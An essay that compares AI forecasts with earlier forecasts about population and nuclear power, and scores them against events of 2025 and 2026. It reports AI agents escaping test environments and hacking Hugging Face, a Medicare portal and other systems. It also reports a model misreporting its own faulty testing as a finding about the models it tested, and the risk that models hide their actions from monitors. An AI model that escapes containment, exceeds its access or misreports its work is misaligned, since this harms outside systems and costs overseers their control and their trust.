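By the end of 2025, the forecasters expected slower progress than they had at the start of the year. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defined this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The AI Futures Project explained that coding agents had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months.

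The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent score mainly reflected things like benchmarks and data centers. It considered AI's effect on the speed of AI research the most important part of the forecast, and the forecasters' own figure for that part was only 17 percent. The forecasters replied that they had mostly revised their estimate of the starting point. For example, forecasters might think AI already makes research 30 percent faster and predict 50 percent by the end of the year, then learn that the true figure was 10 percent at the start and 30 percent at the end. The speedup rose by the 20 points they predicted, but a comparison with their original starting point shows no progress.

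This is a fair defense of the predicted rate, but the starting point was also part of the forecast, and the rest of the scenario depends on how much AI speeds up research. The forecasters also disagreed about what the 17 percent meant. One of them described it as progress 17 percent slower than predicted, which would be a much smaller miss.

The critic also pointed out that *AI 2027* and more moderate views make similar predictions until AI becomes far more general. The scenario's early successes therefore do little to confirm its later predictions, just as data from the growth phase could not confirm the collapse that World3 projected.

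*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted that by 2027 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Aschenbrenner was wrong that open-source models would fade.

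### What the skeptics predicted

Skeptics have given fewer dates, which makes their record harder to judge. In early 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind these models, was hitting a wall. On an ordinary reading he was wrong, though he can reply that later systems combined deep learning with other methods.

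Marcus also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, with tests that included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk did not accept. Marcus deserves credit for naming a date and tests that others could check, but the date is still three years away.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a less prominent skeptic who is a programmer, made more specific claims. It predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most AI researchers or coders, would not substantially speed up software projects, and would have taken many jobs in only a few fields. These predictions could still come true, and the *AI 2027* author who commented on the list agreed with most of it as a median forecast. But the programmer also thought AI would be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", which the mathematical results of 2026 have already refuted.

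Schubert (2026) argued in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that people who prefer solid trends to speculation no longer have good reason to expect human-level AI to be far off. A reader commented on the article that the new evidence amounted to AI companies' revenue and a disputed graph of time horizons, and that narrow AI can make plenty of money. The objection was reasonable in May, but the evidence on capability has grown since.

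### Capability in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, beating the previous high of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score was above the trend since late 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, but the researchers caution that it is a single data point.

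AI has also moved from contest problems to research mathematics. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version. A research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day of work, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

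Progress is uneven, however. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra held the record in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 still led in software engineering.

### Slower effects on work and research

Epoch also tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's employees. In October its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees. In one experiment, Astra limited the text of the models it was testing so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

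*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard. The two models roughly tie on the Capabilities Index, but Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent on the test and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, so a benchmark score is evidently a poor guide to how much of a job a model can do.

Even when a model's work meets 82 percent of the requirements, a person has to find and fix the rest. Hong and her colleagues suggest that this is one reason economic effects lag behind benchmarks. They had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it. If other jobs work the same way, small gains in capability could produce sudden changes once a model can do the work acceptably. Eleven tasks at one research group are too few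 to show how common this is.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reports no significant acceleration in Google DeepMind's AI progress, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

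Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work without speeding up overall progress, if that also depends on computing power and people's decisions. Or AI's contribution might have grown since October. Google had an interest in making each statement, since a lack of acceleration is reassuring in a safety report and self-improvement is impressive in an interview about new products. The October report gives measurements, so it is better evidence for the period it covers. The four Gemini models that Google released in five weeks show how often it releases models, not how fast they improve.

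### Forecasts of harm

Very few forecasts of harm from AI can be scored yet. In his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been, as he acknowledged in a remark quoted by Second Thoughts. *AI 2027* may have underestimated harm. It predicted no more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. Its authors later named a possible counterexample from 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly prompted it.

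An AI's ability to cause harm is different from harm itself. Epoch's researchers found that an openly available model could break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, but they did this offline and harmed nobody.

The extinction forecasts will be almost impossible to score even in 2100. Nobody could score them if humanity had died out, and its survival would favor the superforecasters only slightly. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62 percent and the experts 97 percent, a ratio of 1.03 to 1.

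### Which way the errors ran

A group called AI Digest ran a survey of forecasts for 2025 that covered both AI's capabilities and its economic effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey, and the AI Futures Project gives some of the results. Respondents overestimated the top SWE-bench score, expecting 88 percent by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81 percent. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, expecting only about half of the actual amount.

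| Kind of forecast | Made in | About | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2022 | Benchmarks and the Olympiad | Far too low |
| Capability | 2025 | Software repair in 2025 | Somewhat too high |
| Capability | 2025 | Scientific breakthroughs by 2027 (the programmer) | Too low |
| Economic effect | 2025 | AI companies' revenue | Too low |
| Economic effect | 2025 | AI's effect on the speed of AI research | Too high |
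| Harm | 2021 | Propaganda | Too high |

Forecasts of AI capabilities have more often been too low than too high, and the people who expected the least progress made the largest errors. Forecasts of economic effects have been too high or too low depending on whether they were about money or productivity. One scenario about propaganda is not enough to show whether forecasts of harm tend to be too high or too low.

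Forecasts of the outcomes that matter most to either side, such as mass unemployment, AI that runs its own research without people, or a loss of human control, have no track record yet. The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

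## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will escape human control, so people who want to judge one often look for an older forecast that resembles it. Recht compares AI forecasts to the population alarms. In his account, *The Population Bomb* made the prophecy, World3 added charts and numbers, and today's AI forecasters have inherited the style and the exponential curves. He thinks computer models give such warnings an "illusory objectivity". He also borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics and uses it for calculations that present a choice between values as a technical matter and so leave the decision to approved experts.

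This describes some uses of World3 and the IIASA models fairly well, but a warning can be true even if its charts are misleading. Recht puts climate activists in the same tradition, and *Global 2000* was right about carbon dioxide.

Recht also makes a more original argument, which is hard to reconcile with his comparison. The MIT team had no power over the world economy, whereas AI companies have enormous sums to spend on making their predictions come true. He therefore calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", assembled from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives. If he is right, *AI 2027* is closer to the Atomic Energy Commission's plans for reactors than to Ehrlich's prediction of a famine that nobody was trying to bring about, and readers have more reason to take it seriously. Recht does take it seriously, since he ends by saying that the technologists'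 desires "are what should scare us".

Recht's label fits only half of *AI 2027*. Companies do want AI that can carry out research, but the ending in which humanity dies is meant as a warning, and Recht quotes no company that wants it. A large budget also doesn't guarantee results. The Atomic Energy Commission had government money and full order books, yet American nuclear capacity in 2000 was less than an eighth of the Commission's lowest forecast. So far, AI companies have bought computing power roughly on the schedule in *AI 2027*, but have fallen well behind it in speeding up AI research.

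### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker had made a similar comparison years earlier. *Harvard psychologist*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarizes an op-ed in which he listed AI with overpopulation, resource shortages and nuclear war, and likened some threats to the Y2K bug, a fault that many people expected to disable computers on January 1, 2000. Y2K is an ambiguous example of a false alarm. Little went wrong partly because companies and governments heeded the warning and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. But countries that spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that the danger was also exaggerated.

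In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who coauthored *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thought such debates reward clever insults more than truth. He repeated his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". He also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing until an AI knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

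Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his own argument needs no special theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will at some point pass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason for it to do so just below the human level. He also reviewed Pinker's predictions. In 2022, when language models could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would not solve such problems. In 2023, Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Larger models have since learned to count trophies and do much else.

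These failures are a good reason to distrust Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be able to do. They are weaker evidence about whether AI will kill people, because an AI that surpasses mathematicians might still do what its owners tell it.

The debate about AI also reverses the sides of the resource disputes. Ehrlich and the MIT team feared disaster because they expected invention to run into limits, while Simon was hopeful because he expected it to continue. With AI, Alexander is afraid because he expects invention to continue, while Pinker is reassured by its limits. Continual improvement in technology prevents the catastrophe in World3 and causes the one in *AI 2027*.

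Ehrlich's best-known mistake was to underestimate technology, so it is a poor model for how Alexander's forecast might fail. If AI stalls, Kahn's flying platforms and Häfele's breeder reactors would be better precedents. Alexander could still repeat another of Ehrlich's mistakes by underestimating how people will respond to the danger. Farmers responded by changing their seeds, and engineers may likewise learn to control AI. Someone who trusts Simon about human ingenuity has reason to expect both powerful AI and serious efforts to make it safe, but Simon's record doesn't show which will come first.

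### Ehrlich or Szilard

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Ehrlich to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone. The article calls both men fatalists, predicts that history will prove Yudkowsky "just as wrong as Ehrlich", and says that evolution has made people see doom where there is none. That may explain why false alarms spread, but people prone to false alarms can also face real dangers.

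Anyone who argues this way can find a precedent to suit them:

| | A forecaster who was right | A forecaster who was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to go well | Simon on metal prices | Strauss on cheap electricity |
| Expects AI to go badly | Szilard on the chain reaction | Ehrlich on famine |

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a way Rutherford could be wrong. If an atom of some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another atom, and the number of neutrons would double at every step. Starting from one neutron, 80 doublings give about 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons, enough to split roughly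 half a kilogram of uranium.

Rutherford was right that the method he knew used far more energy than it released, because experimenters fired particles at atoms and nearly always missed. But he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a different method. Szilard took the danger seriously enough to patent the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assign the patent to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret.

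But Szilard did not know which element would work. He first favored beryllium, which was wrong, and his later experiments failed too. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any point in maintaining the patent. That same week, chemists in Berlin were reporting evidence that uranium atoms split. Szilard withdrew his letter a month later, and by December 1942 he and Enrico Fermi's team had a reactor running in Chicago. Someone scoring his forecast in the autumn of 1938 might reasonably have called it a failure.

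Szilard's case is a reason not to dismiss every argument that relies on exponential growth. A chain reaction grows if, on average, more than one neutron from each split atom goes on to split another, and it dies out if fewer than one does. Physicists could measure that average in a laboratory. The corresponding question for AI is whether each generation of models speeds up work on the next by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Answering that question would tell us more than any resemblance to Szilard or Ehrlich. Google reported no such acceleration in October, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it began in the summer.

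### A danger without a price

Simon expected rising prices to make people respond to scarcity. Nobody trades control over AI, so losing it raises no price that would prompt a response. If prices were the only possible warning, AI developers would get none until it was too late.

The events of 2026 show that some warning is possible. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. From September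 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. By then, American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

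People disagree about what these incidents signal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", and that a more capable group with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discussed an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal. Korman considered it an ordinary security problem and thought that the companies' fixation on a "machine god" was making such problems worse. Both interpretations support stronger barriers around AI agents, but only Amodei's gives a reason to slow down the whole field.

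An incident also gives people a weaker incentive to act than a high price does. A miner who responds to a high copper price keeps the profit, but an AI company that stops to make its models safer may fall behind its rivals. An incident also warns people only if they notice it, and a model that can hide what it is doing might cause no visible trouble until people could no longer stop it.

In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment. The delay therefore shows that a company can act before it has an accident, but not that accidents reliably make companies act. One reader asked whether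 Anthropic might have been about to move on to later stages of training anyway, and another replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project of how much such measures would achieve:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
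| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before each new model helps | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay achieves little in the model because research continues during it. The 14-day wait achieves more because it applies to every new AI model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that requires the six-week delay. These estimates are highly uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. His group wants a much longer slowdown, and low estimates of what short delays achieve support its case.

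Scarce metals and uncontrolled AI therefore differ, though not completely. Losing control of AI is more like damaging the ozone layer than running short of copper. Scientists had to look for the ozone damage and persuade governments to act, and in that case they succeeded.

### Slow reactors and fast software

Utilities needed about a decade to build a reactor, and each one cost more than they expected, whereas a company can copy a trained model onto another computer in minutes. If this difference matters as much as it seems to, the history of nuclear power gives little reason to expect AI to arrive later than predicted. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that four years earlier models could hardly program, but they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He describes political institutions as very slow by comparison.

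In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan draw a different conclusion from the fact that institutions change slowly. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a growing gap between its performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and on open-ended tasks. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast capabilities improve. A hospital that buys a better model still has to decide who checks its advice, who is liable for mistakes and which staff to retrain.

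Their argument is convincing for medicine and office work, and it fits the slow economic effects researchers have measured so far. It is less convincing for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's agents did not need Hugging Face to adopt them before they attacked it. A criminal with a capable model can also act without waiting for approval, while the people who must repair the software usually work in organizations that require it. Slow institutions would then delay the benefits of AI and the defenses against it more than they delay the attacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take this problem seriously, calling society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

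Nuclear weapons developed quickly and nuclear electricity slowly. The United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years after scientists discovered that uranium splits. Building the bomb took one determined government and a few large factories, while nuclear electricity depended on thousands of decisions by utilities, regulators and customers. In 1970, 25 years after the war, reactors still supplied less than 2 percent of the world's electricity. A forecaster who used either technology as a guide to the other would have been badly wrong.

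AI also depends on things that take time to build. Training the largest models requires chips, data centers and power stations, and AI companies' plans for these can slip just as utilities' plans did. But once a company has trained a model, shortages of these things do much less to stop it from spreading.

### Developers who warn about their own product

Strauss promised cheap electricity and long lives. In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission estimated in a study that a worst-case accident could kill 45,000 people, and it kept the study from the public until 1973. AI companies say openly that their product might kill everyone. A warning that goes against the speaker's interest is usually more credible than a reassurance that serves it, but whether this applies to the AI companies depends on whether their warnings actually go against their interest.

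Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three ways in which warnings about AI might help the companies that build it. Customers may conclude that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone can also do routine office work. Talk of extinction may distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. And if governments decide that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI, those companies will have fewer competitors, which economists call regulatory capture.

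Alexander thinks all three explanations are false. He cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that frightening the public would be a foolish way to sell a product.

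His point about timing is the best of the three. A belief can't have come from a financial interest that the person acquired afterwards, just as Simon's pessimism about population can't have come from his later enthusiasm for it. The survey shows that concern extends well beyond the companies, though worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, and agreement among experts did not make the famine forecasts right. His claim that the plot would be foolish is weaker, because companies sometimes do foolish things and this warning has not obviously hurt sales. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay. One morning's trading proves little about investors' reasons, but it shows that announcing caution need not lower a company's share price.

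Sincere people can also have their judgment distorted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts this good outcome more than he argues for it. In Amodei's view, AI is dangerous enough to need a careful company at the front, but not so dangerous that the company should close. Like the forecasts of famine and electricity demand, this view justifies what the forecaster is already doing. Amodei may hold it because it is true, and he also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

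A reader of StanislavKrym's post gave an example of this reasoning. Suppose a company sees an 80 percent chance that things will go well if it leads a fast race, but only a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Dropping out alone then looks like a mistake. But if three companies each believe this about themselves, at least two must be wrong, and each has the same motive to think it is the one that is right.

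Szilard is a precedent for this too. In 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German atomic bomb. He then worked on the American project because he feared that Germany would get there first. The fear was reasonable, but Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In 1945 Szilard organized a petition against using the American bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender, and the government used it anyway. So nuclear scientists did warn about what they were building, and the contrast with AI holds better for the people who sold reactors than for the people who invented them.

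Opponents of AI regulation have interests as well. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups have promoted many of the recent attacks on people who warn about AI, but accepts that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Money on both sides is a reason to check everyone's evidence, but it doesn't show whose forecast is right.

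### Why an ordinary bet cannot settle it

Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire of the exchange, quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Pinker had explained part of the problem in an earlier essay. Past wars and cyberattacks include a few extreme events, but too few to estimate how often still worse ones will happen, so "all we know is that very bad things can happen." This counts against both Alexander's one in three and any certainty that the true figure is close to zero.

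Simon and Ehrlich could settle their bet because both were alive in 1990 and could check the price of metals. Someone who expects human extinction has nothing to gain from a normal bet, because nobody would be left to collect. People could also live through many years of serious danger, and every warning from those years would seem to have failed. If the chance of extinction were 10 percent in each decade, humanity would still have a 73 percent chance of surviving three decades.

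Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky found a partial solution in January 2017 by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky can enjoy whether or not the world ends. If AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

The price seems to imply that Yudkowsky saw at least a 50 percent chance of doom, but this ignores the fact that most people would rather have money now than later. Let *d* be the yearly interest he would want for waiting if there were no danger, and *p* the chance of doom. The bet breaks even for him when

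100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 ÷ (1 + *d*)¹³

| Interest he would want for waiting | Chance of doom at which he breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

So someone could make the same bet while nearly certain of survival or while seriously doubting it, depending on a preference that nobody else can observe. In effect, Caplan made a loan at 5.5 percent above inflation. Anyone who expected the world to end would do better with a bank loan at a lower rate, since the bank couldn't collect after the end either. Yudkowsky also joked that he was making the bet to exploit Caplan's habit of winning. If Caplan collects in 2030, the result will count against people who expected doom in the 2020s, but hardly at all against those who expect it in 2040.

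Pinker has suggested that bets should be about predictions people can verify. That would work where the two sides predict different values for something that can be measured before any catastrophe, such as how often AI agents attack systems without being told to, or how much faster AI makes AI research. Both sides would have to give their numbers in advance. Amodei could call the Hugging Face attack a sign of worse to come, and Korman could call a similar breach routine, because neither view came with a published estimate of how many such incidents to expect.

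### Old habits in new forecasts

Whatever the differences between AI and reactors, forecasters can still mislead themselves and their readers in the same ways.

Companies still publish targets in the form of forecasts. Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, which also asks whether Anthropic is buying too little computing power if he believes this. A company's spending can show how confident it is in its own forecast, but even a confident company might order fewer chips than its forecast implies, because ordering too many may bankrupt it while ordering too few only slows its growth. Amodei's claim that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" is harder to test, because "could" is compatible with any outcome.

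The results still depend on the inputs. The AI Futures Project's figures for the six-week delay depend on how much of AI progress its model attributes to research that continues during the delay, and how much to the size of the next training run. Someone who thought that size mattered more would get a longer delay from the same calendar. World3's results similarly depended on which quantities its modelers allowed to compound. Keepin had to work backwards with a calculator, but the AI Futures Project has put its model online, where readers can change the assumptions themselves.

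The retreat from forecast to scenario has begun with AI too, and both critics and authors have blurred the distinction. Pinker calls *AI 2027* a forecast and notes that 2027 was about six weeks away when he wrote. The authors had called 2027 their modal, or single most likely, year and said that their medians were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 25 percent chance, 2028 a 20 percent chance, 2029 a 15 percent chance and all later years together 40 percent, with no later year above 15 percent, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, and there is a 75 percent chance that the event will not happen in 2027. Pinker also counts down to the wrong event. In the story, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, but in the passage he quotes it kills people in mid-2030.

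Even so, readers expect something to happen in the year a title names, and the authors should not be able to take credit for the title if they are right but fall back on their medians if they are wrong. Recht's label creates the opposite problem, because if *AI 2027* is a design document, its authors get no credit for foresight when it is right but can still be embarrassed when it is wrong.

Amodei's September warning will be an early test of whether anyone can do better. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the whole internet. If no such attack comes by September 2027, he can credit better safeguards, and his critics can say there was never any danger. But his claim was about capability, so researchers can test it on an isolated copy of part of the internet without waiting for an attack, whereas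 Ehrlich's critics had no equivalent test for famine.
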